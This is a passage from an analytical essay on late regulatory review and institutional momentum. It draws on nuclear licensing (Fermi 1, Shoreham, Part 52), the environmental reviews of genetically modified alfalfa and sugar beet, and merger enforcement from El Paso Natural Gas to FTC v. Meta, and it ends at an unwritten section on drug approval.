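In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a reactor, later called Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie. The site was about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from Toledo. Fermi 1 was a fast breeder, a fairly new type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes.

The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, examined the plan. The Supreme Court later described the committee's report as "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe. The AEC issued a provisional permit on 4 August 1956 anyway, without a public hearing, as the law then allowed.

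Three labour unions intervened at the end of that month. The AEC heard evidence for much of 1957 and confirmed the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959. The permit stayed in force throughout, so the company could keep building the reactor while the unions argued against it. The AEC conceded that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material. It expected research to settle the question before the plant started. In June 1960 a divided appeals court set the permit aside, holding that the AEC had to make the same definite safety finding before construction as before operation.

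### Whether the AEC stayed free to refuse

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 12 June 1961. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that the AEC could leave its definite finding until the company applied to operate. He also addressed the unions' fear that the AEC would be unable to ignore an enormous investment. The AEC and the company had both conceded that the law forbade the AEC to consider the investment at all. The company was building "at its own risk" and might never receive an operating licence.

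Brennan also listed the remaining steps. The company had to file a full report on hazards, the advisory committee had to investigate and report publicly, and the unions could demand another hearing and then go to court. Even a licensed reactor would reach full power only in stages, with a public hearing at each. The Court would not assume that these safeguards would fail.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, read the Act as requiring the safety finding before construction. He wrote that once "millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He thought money was only part of the reason, because "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

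Brennan described what the AEC had authority to do, and Douglas described what its officials were likely to do, so both could be right. The majority's safeguards kept a refusal legally possible but did not make it easier for officials who had approved the project to declare it a waste.

Even officials with no pride at stake would have had a reason to become more lenient once a plant was built. Suppose a plant costs 80 to build and will produce electricity worth 100. Before construction, the project is worth 20, so an official weighing harm against value would reject it if the expected harm exceeded 20. After construction, the 80 cannot be recovered and the plant is worth 100, so the same official would refuse only if the expected harm exceeded 100. The Act was meant to prevent this shift by setting a safety standard that did not depend on the plant's value. But the standard, "adequate protection",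 is vague, and officials who wanted a plant to run could interpret it leniently.

### The fuel melt of 1966

Fermi 1 did start in stages. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) dealt with a request to run the reactor at no more than one megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of its planned output. On 5 October 1966, after the AEC had allowed higher power, some of the fuel melted, but the damage stayed inside the plant. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969), more than three years later, the committee was still considering the company's preparations to restart.

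The accident shows that the unions' fears had some basis, and that a reactor could pass the AEC's final review with a serious fault. It does not show that Douglas was right about momentum, which would require evidence that the AEC would have refused the same reactor if the company had not already built it. It also does not show that an earlier decision would have been safer. Officials working from incomplete plans in 1956 knew less than those who later examined the finished reactor, and they could easily have missed the same fault. The lack of injuries outside the plant supports the majority only a little, since one contained accident is weak evidence of how bad the next might be.

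### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) planned to open a plant at Shoreham, in Suffolk County, New York, by 1973. Newsday puts the original estimate at $65 million to $75 million. LILCO then enlarged the design, and delays and costs mounted. It finished the plant in 1984. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* reports that LILCO put the cost at $5.6 billion.

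By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing from the AEC, required an evacuation plan. *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (Roberts, 1986), a White House memo, explained that the plan had to be prepared and tested in an exercise, typically with local officials taking part. Suffolk County began writing a plan in 1982, but in 1983 its legislature voted 15 to 1 that safe evacuation was impossible. The county told the NRC that emergency preparedness "does not and will not exist" and asked it to end the licensing case. New York State also refused to take part.

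The county and the state lost when they tried to do more than withhold help. In 1985 an appeals court declined to block a licence for low-power tests although the evacuation question was unresolved, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1985). The county also made it a crime to play the part of county officials in an emergency exercise without its approval. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986) records that a federal court held that the Atomic Energy Act overrode this law, so the county could not punish people for standing in for officials it kept at home.

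In October 1987 the NRC dropped the requirement that state and local governments take part in evacuation planning. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reports that New York State then pressed harder to close Shoreham. In May 1988 Governor Mario Cuomo and LILCO reached a tentative agreement with a "standstill clause", under which the plant would not run above test level even if the NRC licensed it (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Cuomo wanted the plant destroyed so that nobody could revive it.

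The two sides settled in 1989, and a state agency agreed to take the Shoreham plant for one dollar. The NRC granted the full licence six weeks later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *All Dressed Up and No Place to Glow*, but the plant never ran commercially.

### Why the refusal held

The licence depended on the participation of county officials, whom the NRC did not control. They could keep the plant shut by staying away, without having to prove the reactor unsafe or win a vote at the NRC. The pressures Douglas described were much weaker on them than on the federal regulator, because they had not approved the project's safety and they answered to the people who would have had to flee an accident.

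The county's refusal could stop the plant until 1987. The NRC then removed the condition and granted the licence, so the refusal alone was no longer enough. Richard Kessel, a former head of the Long Island Power Authority, told the Long Island Press that without the state's deal Shoreham "would have operated commercially".

The state could make the deal because it had other powers and had used the delay to prepare them. In 1986 it created the Long Island Power Authority, which could buy LILCO's shares or assets and close the plant. The state's Public Service Commission controlled electricity rates. Suffolk County and some homeowners were also suing LILCO for $8.7 billion, alleging that it had lied to obtain rate increases that kept construction going. The county kept refusing long enough for the state to negotiate an end to the project, which the purchase then made permanent.

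The refusal was not necessarily right. The NRC concluded that the plant met its standards, and a health physicist at the nearby Brookhaven National Laboratory told the Long Island Press that he was happy to live beside it. The county based its case on the shape of Long Island, a long strip with few ways out, and no accident ever tested that argument. New York also had to arrange for other power stations to supply the electricity.

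### Who paid for Shoreham

LILCO could pass much of its loss to its customers, although Brennan had reasoned that a company building without an operating licence was risking its own money. Newsday reports that the 1989 agreement left customers to pay most of a bill that had reached $6 billion by 1994. They got a little back through the suit against LILCO, in which a lawyer recommended a $400 million cut in rates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Settles Racketeering Suit* (1989). Suffolk had also assessed the plant too highly for property tax, and the Long Island Press (2011) found its residents still paying an extra 2.5 percent on their electricity bills to make up the difference.

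The people whose representatives had rejected the plant therefore paid for it without ever using it. Most of that money had been spent before the refusal, and they would probably have paid much of it through their bills even if Shoreham had run. Because of the refusal, they lost the plant's electricity and had to pay to dismantle a reactor that the low-power tests had made radioactive. The withdrawal cost was therefore much smaller than $5.6 billion, though still large.

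Brennan's warning to investors works only if they expect to bear the loss. If customers will cover it, a company has less reason to settle the evacuation plan before it starts building.

### Combined licences

In 1989 the NRC adopted new licensing rules, called Part 52. A company can now apply for a single combined licence to build and operate a plant, and can use a design the NRC has already certified and a site it has already approved. The public can contest the design, the site and the emergency plans before construction begins, when a refusal would waste little. Some proposals for licensing AI resemble these rules.

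Some questions, such as whether the builders followed the design, can be answered only once the plant is finished. The licence therefore lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with acceptance criteria. Before the plant can run, the NRC must find that it meets all the criteria. An opponent who wants a hearing at that point must make an initial showing that the plant has failed or will fail one of the criteria, and that the failure matters for safety.

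Officials still face pressure from an anxious owner to let a finished plant operate, but they have less room to give in. It is harder to be lenient about whether a pump delivers its required flow than about whether a whole reactor offers adequate protection. The weakness is that a safety concern is difficult to raise later if nobody wrote a test for it in advance, and the burden of proof now falls on whoever raises it.

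Part 52 also depends on having a nearly complete design before construction, which Fermi 1 did not have. Even a mature design changes during construction. Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, the first American reactors built under combined licences, needed federal approval for many departures from their certified design. The NRC accepts in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026) that some of these changes may not have been important to safety. The older two-step route remains available, and in March 2026 the NRC added another set of rules, Part 53, for any type of reactor.

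### The backfit rule

The NRC keeps its power over a plant after licensing it, and operating experience regularly reveals hazards that designers missed. But owners want protection from a regulator that keeps changing its requirements. The backfit rule, section 50.109 of the NRC's regulations, is the compromise. A backfit is a change to an existing plant, or to how its owner runs it, that a new or revised NRC requirement makes necessary.

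Before ordering one, the NRC must ordinarily show two things:

- the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security;
- that increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at the plant.

Suppose a thicker wall would cost $2 million at the design stage and $40 million in a finished plant, and the added safety is worth $10 million. The NRC could reasonably require the wall in new designs but not in old plants. The late reviewer in the hospital example makes a similar calculation, but the NRC has to make its calculation openly and defend it.

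Under the rule, the NRC does not have to justify the cost of changes needed to make a plant comply with its existing licence or the regulations, or to ensure adequate protection. An appeals court struck down an earlier version in 1987 because its wording could have let the NRC weigh costs when deciding what adequate protection required. Cost can therefore stop the NRC from requiring an improvement above the minimum, but it is not a legal excuse for a plant that falls below it. However, the NRC sets that minimum, and a regulator reluctant to order expensive repairs can set it low.

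### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. The order called for "stringent thresholds" for changes the NRC may require to a reactor's design once construction has begun. The July 2026 proposal is part of the NRC's response. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the final version for 26 February 2027, about three months after the order's deadline.

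The proposal is milder on design changes than the order suggests. It would stop the NRC from imposing a change on a certified design merely to keep plants alike, but the NRC could still impose changes on six other grounds. Builders could also depart from more of the certified design without asking first.

The provisions on early construction go further. Companies could build parts of a plant without any licence if the work would not affect the parts' safety functions. If the NRC had approved the same design for general reuse and a plant of that design was running, a company could start on much of the rest as soon as the NRC accepted its application for review. The reactor vessel and the main cooling and control systems would have to wait. Early work would be "entirely at the risk" of the company and would have no bearing on the licence. Brennan made the same argument in 1961. The danger Douglas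 saw would begin before the construction permit was issued, though requiring a running plant of the same design would remove much of the uncertainty that surrounded Fermi 1.

The NRC would treat questions settled for such a design as closed in later licensing cases. It could reopen them if it found a safety problem, but for plants licensed in two steps it would have to satisfy the backfit rule. That rule may change too. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a further proposal to revise how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants.

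The July proposal would also let companies fit emergency planning zones to each reactor's design, according to an NRC (2026) announcement. Smaller zones may be sensible for smaller reactors, but fewer communities would take part in the planning.

The NRC's rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) has already loosened the procedure for mandatory licensing hearings, effective 15 May. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline shows no earlier proposal for that rule. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose public report Brennan had counted among the safeguards at Fermi 1, is cutting its work to the legal minimum. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order* reports that the committee will review only licensing issues that are "truly novel and noteworthy" unless the NRC asks for more.

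## Genetically modified crops: an environmental review finished after planting

The nuclear regulator must refuse a licence to a plant that fails its safety standard, however much the owner has spent. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 sets no such standard. An agency must study the effects of a major decision before making it, but may go ahead even if it expects serious damage. The study can change the outcome only by changing officials' minds. In two cases about genetically modified crops, the Department of Agriculture finished the study years after farmers had started planting.

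### What the Act requires

An agency usually begins with a short environmental assessment. If this finds no significant effect, the agency publishes the finding and can act. Otherwise it must write an environmental impact statement, a much longer study that compares the proposal with alternatives and goes out for public comment. Courts check whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences, but they can't order it to choose the least harmful option.

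The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires agencies to finish either study before any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". A regulation also barred agencies from limiting their choice of reasonable alternatives while they were still writing the full statement. The Council on Environmental Quality removed that regulation, among others, in 2025.

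### A promise made before the study

The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, gave up hunting grey whales in the 1920s, after commercial whaling had almost wiped them out. When the whales came off the endangered list in 1994, the tribe wanted to resume hunting and asked the federal government to obtain a quota from the International Whaling Commission. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration agreed in writing in March 1996. It did not promise an environmental assessment until July 1997, after a lawyer for two conservation groups complained. That October it signed a second agreement with the tribe, and four days later it published the final assessment, which found no significant effect.

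In *Metcalf v. Daley*, Judge Trott (2000) wrote for a two-to-one majority that the study came too late. The agency could have made its promise conditional on the study's results, but it had not, so a finding of serious harm might have put it in breach of contract. The court ordered a new assessment. If that was also challenged, the agency would have to prove that it had been objective.

Judge Kleinfeld dissented because the majority had not identified anything wrong with the assessment itself. He argued that an agency naturally wants its own proposals to go ahead, and that judges who punish agencies for showing this will only drive them into "the land of winks and nods". He also thought the agency could still change its mind, since nobody could hunt a whale until the government had completed further regulatory steps.

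Kleinfeld's test is easier to apply, and it would save agencies from studying plans that may come to nothing. But much of an assessment depends on what its writers count as "significant", and a reader can't easily tell whether a promise influenced that judgement. The agency wrote a second short assessment and again decided against a full statement, but in December 2002 the appeals court ruled that one was necessary, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Makah Tribal Whale Hunt Chronology*.

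### How commitments build up

Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge in Boston and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the best-known judicial account of why late studies fail. Maine wanted to build a cargo terminal on uninhabited Sears Island and connect it to the mainland by a causeway. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the impact statement was inadequate and asked the court to halt construction. The trial judge refused, partly because the state could remove the causeway if it lost the case.

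Breyer (1989), in *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, replied that being able to remove a causeway does not mean that anyone will. As construction advances, suppliers, workers and local officials come to depend on the project. Businesses that move to the island will lobby against returning to a mainland site. If a court then orders a better study, the officials who read it will be less willing to abandon a nearly finished project than one barely started. Breyer called this the difficulty of stopping "a bureaucratic steam roller". He sent the case back, and the trial court halted the project two months later (Environmental Law Reporter, *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, 1989).

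Breyer compared the National Environmental Policy Act with an Alaskan land law that limits how much a project may harm native hunting and fishing. If an agency breaks that limit, a court can order it to change the project even after work has begun. Under the Act, a court can normally only order another study. Delay therefore does more damage to a review that can only inform the agency's decision than to one that enforces a standard.

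Breyer took it as given that agencies are reluctant to change course after a late study, but he offered no figures on how often they do. The crop cases are a chance to examine that reluctance.

### Alfalfa

Farmers grow alfalfa mainly as hay for livestock. Monsanto owned the rights to a variety that survives glyphosate, the weedkiller it sold as Roundup, so a farmer could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Federal rules presumed that certain engineered plants were pests until the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, decided otherwise, so the crop stayed off the market by default.

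Monsanto and its licensee, Forage Genetics, applied for approval in 2004. APHIS had already authorised almost 300 field trials over eight years. It wrote a short environmental assessment and received 663 comments, of which 520 opposed approval. In June 2005 it lifted all restrictions without writing a full environmental impact statement.

Two conventional seed farms and several environmental groups sued about eight months later. They feared that bees would carry the engineered gene into ordinary alfalfa, which organic buyers would then reject. They did not ask for a halt to planting while the case was pending, so farmers continued. More than 3,000 farmers in 48 states planted about 220,000 acres of the engineered alfalfa, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010).

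In February 2007 Judge Charles Breyer ruled that APHIS should have written a full environmental impact statement. APHIS had argued that even the loss of all unmodified alfalfa in the United States would not be a significant effect, because the gene was harmless to people and livestock. The judge accepted that the gene was harmless to health, but held that contaminating ordinary alfalfa with it was itself an environmental harm. In March he cancelled the approval and banned new planting from the 30th, which gave farmers who had already bought seed about three weeks to plant it.

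APHIS needed about two years to write the statement, and the companies expected the acreage to grow about fivefold by 2008. APHIS asked the judge to let planting continue in the meantime, subject to conditions such as minimum distances between fields. The judge refused in May, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum and Order re: Permanent Injunction* (2007). Growers' contracts already contained similar conditions, and contamination had occurred anyway. The judge also wrote that "having the authority and effectively using the authority are two different matters", and APHIS admitted that it could not inspect even the existing fields.

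But he let farmers harvest and sell what they had already planted, and he let 76 seed growers fulfil their contracts. Stopping further planting would cost much less. The modified alfalfa brought in only 15 percent of Forage Genetics' revenue, the companies could store unsold seed, and they had chosen to sell it knowing about the objections. The ban on new planting lasted a little over three years.

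### When a court may order a stop

Monsanto and the government appealed against the ban but did not contest the cancellation of the approval. The ban was an injunction, which directly orders people to do something or not to do it. Cancelling an approval (vacatur) is a separate remedy that returns the crop to its earlier legal status.

In June 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the injunction by seven votes to one. Justice Alito wrote that anyone seeking a permanent injunction must show four things:

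- they have suffered an injury that nobody can repair;
- money would not compensate for it;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides justifies the order;
- the order would not harm the public interest.

The lower courts seemed to assume that an injunction was the normal response to a missing impact statement. Alito rejected that presumption, so the burden of proof stays on the objectors even when the agency has broken the law. He also faulted the trial judge for forbidding even a partial approval. APHIS might, for example, allow the crop only in a remote area with no other alfalfa nearby, and objectors could sue if such an approval threatened them.

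Justice Stevens, dissenting, doubted that APHIS would ever limit a crop's approval to places where nobody wanted to grow it. As of 2007, the agency had never granted a partial approval, and it could not enforce the conditions it proposed. He thought the judge had good reason to wait for the full statement, because "even minimal deregulation can limit future regulatory options". He gave the example of the farmers who had already planted.

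Although Monsanto won, farmers still could not plant the alfalfa until APHIS made a new decision, because the cancellation of the crop's approval had put it back under regulation. APHIS completed the environmental impact statement in December 2010 and approved the alfalfa again, without restrictions, in January 2011 (Congressional Research Service, 2011).

### Sugar beet

APHIS approved a glyphosate-tolerant sugar beet in March 2005, after nearly 100 field trials and another short assessment. Most growers switched in 2008 and 2009. Opponents sued in January 2008, and Judge Jeffrey White ruled in September 2009 that APHIS should have written a full statement. By then the modified beets covered about 95 percent of US sugar beet acreage, according to Flynn's *GM Sugar Beets Put Back Under USDA Regulation* and a later request to APHIS from Monsanto and KWS, the companies that developed the beet.

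The growers' strongest argument for continuing was a shortage of conventional seed. Seed companies need several years to develop and multiply a variety, and they had moved most of their production to the modified beets. According to the Burrill Report, economists, farmers and sugar processors warned the judge that an immediate ban would have dire economic consequences. In March 2010 he let that year's planting go ahead but told growers to make every effort to use conventional seed in future.

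On 13 August 2010 the judge cancelled the approval of the beets. He declined to add an injunction, following the Supreme Court's alfalfa decision two months earlier, as Faegre Drinker's *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack* (2010) explains. Formally, the beets were now in the same position as the alfalfa, since nobody could plant more without new permission from APHIS.

APHIS soon gave that permission, starting with permits for seedlings that companies would use to produce the next generation of seed. According to Earthjustice's *Federal Court*, an account by lawyers for the objectors, Judge White found that the permits were only "the first step in a multi-step process" leading to commercial production. In November he ordered the companies to pull up the seedlings, but an appeals court reversed him in February 2011, as the Congressional Research Service reports.

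That same month APHIS granted a partial approval. Beets usually flower in their second year, but farmers harvest them for sugar in the first, so most of the risk of spreading pollen comes from fields grown for seed. APHIS therefore freed the sugar crop from regulation, subject to mandatory conditions, and kept the seed crop under permit. The distinction was sensible, but the approval let farmers plant in spring while APHIS was still writing the statement it should have finished first.

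APHIS openly considered the disruption that a halt would cause. Its interim conditions were meant to prevent plant pest risks, limit the effects that concerned the court, and "minimize disruptions to U.S. sugar beet production" (APHIS, 2010). Officials said the country needed the beets to avoid a steep drop in sugar output, according to the Manitoba Co-operator's *USDA Partially Deregulating Biotech Sugar Beets*. APHIS finished the statement in June 2012, after receiving about 25,000 comments, and approved the beets in full in July.

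| | Alfalfa | Sugar beet |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | June 2005 | March 2005 |
| Lawsuit | February 2006 | January 2008 |
| Court finds the study inadequate | February 2007 | September 2009 |
| Already planted | about 220,000 acres | about 95% of US acreage |
| Court cancels the approval | March 2007 | August 2010 |
| Effect on new planting | almost four years without any | no spring planting missed |
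| Full statement | December 2010 | June 2012 |
| Renewed full approval | January 2011 | July 2012 |

The two crops had the same developer, and APHIS made the same legal mistake with both. New planting stopped for one crop and continued for the other, probably in large part because growers of the two crops stood to lose very different amounts. The comparison is imperfect because different judges heard the cases, the Supreme Court's decision came between them, and the risky part of beet farming was easier to separate from the rest.

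### Whether the crops were simply safe

APHIS may have reached the same answer twice because the answer was right, and there is evidence for this. The companies had run hundreds of field trials, and even the judge who stopped the alfalfa accepted that it was harmless to people and livestock. *Biotech Sugar Beets Environmental Impact Statement*, a summary by the farm group Global Farmer Network, reports APHIS's finding that a refusal would lead growers to use more of 12 other herbicides, many of them more toxic than glyphosate, although the total weight of herbicide would fall.

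Approval by itself is weak evidence that a crop is harmless if the agency would probably have approved a harmful one too. Suppose a crop initially seems equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and the agency approves 95% of harmless crops. If it approves only 10% of harmful ones, an approval raises the chance that the crop is harmless from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If dependence on crops already planted leads the agency to approve 90% of harmful ones, the chance rises only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

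The alfalfa case suggests that dependence is not the only reason late reviews fail. New planting had stopped for years and the national hay supply did not rely on the modified variety, yet APHIS approved it without restrictions. Officials might have wanted to vindicate their first decision, as Justice Douglas would have expected. But APHIS had also made clear in court that it would not consider even the disappearance of ordinary alfalfa significant. An agency with that view would approve the crop whether it studied contamination before or after planting.

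There is also a legal explanation. The Hagstrom Report's *USDA deregulates Roundup Ready sugar beets* (2012) notes that the Plant Protection Act specifically required APHIS to evaluate whether the beets were plant pests. If they were not, APHIS had little legal basis for refusing approval, even if the impact statement predicted serious contamination of other farmers' crops.

Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could compare these crops with similar ones for which APHIS completed a full statement before anyone planted them. If APHIS refused or restricted those more often, on similar evidence and under the same law, dependence would be the likely reason. Independent reviewers could also judge the beet evidence without knowing how much of the crop farmers had already planted. APHIS's internal drafts might show whether anyone recommended restrictions and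 then withdrew the recommendation because of the seed shortage. Field records of contamination and resistant weeds would help show whether the crops were harmful, but not whether APHIS would have refused them if they were.

On present evidence, the seed shortage best explains why beet planting continued during the review. The final approvals probably resulted more from the narrow pest law and APHIS's view of what counted as harm. An earlier study would have spared ordinary alfalfa growers two years of exposure, but might well have led to the same approval.

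### Seven County and the limits of judicial review

Objectors could stop the alfalfa because a judge examined APHIS's reasoning closely and cancelled the approval when he found it inadequate. The Supreme Court has since made both close scrutiny and cancellation harder. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided 8–0 on 29 May 2025, concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had blocked the railway, partly because the federal railway board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining it would encourage.

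The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges owe agencies substantial deference on how much to study and in what detail. *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, adds that an agency need not analyse effects it has no authority to prevent, and that a court that finds a study inadequate does not always have to cancel the approval while the agency corrects the study.

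The first of these would have helped APHIS in the alfalfa case, because the agency could have argued that a law about plant pests gave it no power over the spread of a harmless gene. The second makes remand without vacatur easier. That remedy keeps the approval in force, so a project can go ahead during the new study and the commitments Breyer described have more time to build up. There is still a reasonable case for deference, because judges are not ecologists and a lawsuit over one missing chapter can delay a useful project for years.

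Courts' power to cancel, or vacate, agency actions may also become less secure. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* explains that the Supreme Court has left open whether the law allows vacatur. The Court also limited nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which is likely to make vacatur more attractive to objectors and more contested.

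Courts can still find a study inadequate. In 2025 APHIS argued that *Seven County* justified revisiting a U.S. District Court (2025) ruling against its environmental studies of a pest-spraying programme, but it did not formally ask for reconsideration. The judge left the ruling in place and noted that the court had already applied a deferential standard.

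## Mergers and medicines: two fields that moved the review forward

In the crop cases, objectors had to stop something farmers were already doing. Until 1976, American officials usually faced the same problem when they thought a company merger was unlawful. Drug regulators still face it when a later trial finds that a medicine they approved on early evidence doesn't work. In both fields, Congress decided that reviews came too late and changed their timing.

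The Clayton Act forbids one company to buy another if the purchase may substantially reduce competition. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it. Before 1976, neither agency could delay a purchase without a court order, and the government often sued only after the deal was complete. The government won about 90 percent of its merger cases, but it rarely managed to restore the lost competitor.

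### El Paso Natural Gas

In the 1950s El Paso Natural Gas was California's only supplier. Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which already had a line running north from New Mexico, wanted to sell gas there too. El Paso bought the company in 1957, and the Department of Justice quickly sued.

At that point the purchase would have been fairly easy to reverse. Time reported that El Paso had acquired 99.8 percent of Pacific Northwest's stock but was still running the two companies separately. While the lawsuit was pending, El Paso asked the Federal Power Commission, which regulated pipelines and was friendlier to the industry, to approve a full merger, and the Commission approved it.

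The Supreme Court ruled against El Paso in 1964 and ordered it to give up Pacific Northwest "without delay", but that took another ten years. Baer (1996), then head of the FTC's competition bureau, recalled in a speech that El Paso was estimated to make $10 million for every year it kept the company, so it could afford a great deal of litigation. The case reached the Supreme Court eight times in 16 years, according to Time's *Final Word for El Paso*. A lawyer who handled the case for the government told the Senate that the western gas market had stayed uncompetitive for a decade after the Court's ruling.

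A report by the House of Representatives explained why completed mergers are hard to undo. The buyer sells or replaces some of the acquired company's equipment and combines the rest with its own. It absorbs the technology and trademarks, and moves or dismisses the staff. Antitrust lawyers call trying to separate the two companies again "unscrambling the eggs".

### How often the government undid a merger

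In his doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases* (1967), the economist Kenneth Elzinga checked whether El Paso was an unlucky exception by following up the government's other victories. He published the research as *The Antimerger Law* (1969). His sample left out El Paso and consisted of 39 cases that the government had brought by 1960 and had won or settled by 1965.

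Elzinga used the agencies' files to find out what had happened to each acquired business. He asked whether the business was independent again and whether it could survive, and sorted the cases into four categories.

| Rating | Typical outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | A viable business under an independent owner | 6 |
| Sufficient | A viable business, but owned by a small competitor, a firm in a related trade or a very large company | 4 |
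| Deficient | A real sale with one serious gap, such as only part of the business being sold | 8 |
| Unsuccessful | No sale, a trivial one, or a sale to a major competitor or of a business that could not survive | 21 |

About three quarters of the government's victories therefore achieved too little. In the cases with financial data, the government challenged purchases worth $1.13 billion, and the companies gave up assets worth $328 million. Companies that gave up anything did so an average of five and a half years after the purchase.

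Elzinga then made a stricter version of the scale that accounted for delay. He moved a case down one category if the sale came at least three years after the purchase, and two categories if it took five years or more. Only four cases stayed in the top two categories. The government had stopped three of those mergers before they were complete. The fourth was a stock purchase, which can leave the two businesses separate, as El Paso's did at first.

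Baer cites the stricter result, a failure rate of 90 percent. That result is partly circular as evidence about timing, because a merger stopped before completion needs no sale and so can't be rated lower for a slow one. The first scale is fairer. Ten cases passed it, seven of them completed mergers, so the government could sometimes undo a merger properly if it had enough time. Elzinga also had only rough guides for some judgements, such as that a "small" competitor could not be among the ten largest in its market, and another economist might have rated a few cases higher or lower.

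Some of the failures had causes other than lateness. The government often settled for rules about how the merged company could sell its products, which Elzinga found ineffective and expensive to enforce. Judges were reluctant to break up working businesses, and he blamed the government's lawyers for rarely giving judges a detailed breakup plan. But these problems are worse after a merger. Before a merger, a judge who wants two separate companies only has to forbid the deal, and nobody needs to design a new company or find a buyer for it.

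### Notification and waiting

The FTC had tried to solve the problem in 1969 by requiring companies to report planned mergers. But it had no power to make them wait, so they could complete a deal while its staff were still collecting evidence. Between 1956 and 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers but sought a preliminary injunction, a court order delaying the merger until trial, in only 50 cases. Baer takes this as a sign that the agencies learned of the others too late, although they may sometimes have had other reasons for not seeking one.

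The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 added the missing power. It works as follows:

1. Companies planning a merger notify both agencies and supply basic information. Small deals and some other kinds are exempt.
2. They must then wait, ordinarily for up to 30 days. The agencies can end the wait early if they see no problem, and by 1996 they were doing so for well over half of deals.
3. An agency with doubts can issue a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then cannot merge until they have substantially complied and a further period has passed, which was 20 days in 1996.
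4. By the end of that period the agency must go to court, agree a settlement or let the deal go ahead.

Under the Act, the agencies still have to persuade a judge to block a merger, and if they do nothing, it goes ahead once the waiting period ends. The Act mainly changed who gained from delay. El Paso had profited from every year its case lasted, but companies that are slow to hand over their documents now only postpone their own merger. Baer reports that the agencies get cooperation they rarely see once a deal is complete.

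Baer compares El Paso with a similar case from 1995. Questar was the only company carrying gas to Salt Lake City, and it wanted to buy half of Kern River, the only likely rival. The FTC's staff found that the threat of competition was already lowering prices. When the FTC voted to seek an injunction, the two companies dropped the deal. The matter took months, and afterwards Kern River went back to looking for customers. Baer was praising his own agency, and a single comparison can't measure the effect of a law, but the two cases are unusually similar.

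### FTC v. Meta

Officials can also clear a merger in early review and later regret it. The FTC allowed Facebook to buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Clearing a deal doesn't prevent the agency from challenging it later, and in December 2020 the FTC sued to break up Facebook, now called Meta. On 18 November 2025, after a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta.

The passage of time weakened the FTC's case in two ways. First, the statute it relied on is aimed at companies that are breaking the law or are about to. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains, the judge therefore required proof that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, not just in 2012 or 2014. Second, the industry looked very different by 2025. The US District Court for the District of Columbia begins its *Memorandum Opinion* by observing that the industry had "changed markedly" in only the five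 years since the FTC sued.

Another weakness in the FTC's case was its claim that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a minor service called MeWe, in a market for keeping up with friends and family. The judge included TikTok and YouTube in that market, which left Meta without a monopoly. He had doubted the FTC's case long before the trial. According to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*, he dismissed the first complaint and, when he let a revised one proceed in 2022, warned that the agency might face "a tall task" in proving it.

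An earlier lawsuit would have avoided the problem of TikTok, but it might have failed because in 2012 the FTC would have had to predict that Instagram would grow into a serious rival. By the time of the trial, the agency's lawyers could question Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about emails he had written around the time of the purchase, as NewsNation's *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case* describes. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, since the evidence improved while the chance to use it shrank. The late review may also have reached the right answer, since there was less reason to break up the company if new competitors really had ended any monopoly.

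The judge never had to decide whether Meta could separate the apps, so the case adds nothing to Elzinga's evidence on that question. The FTC has appealed, according to Verdict.

### Selling a drug on early evidence

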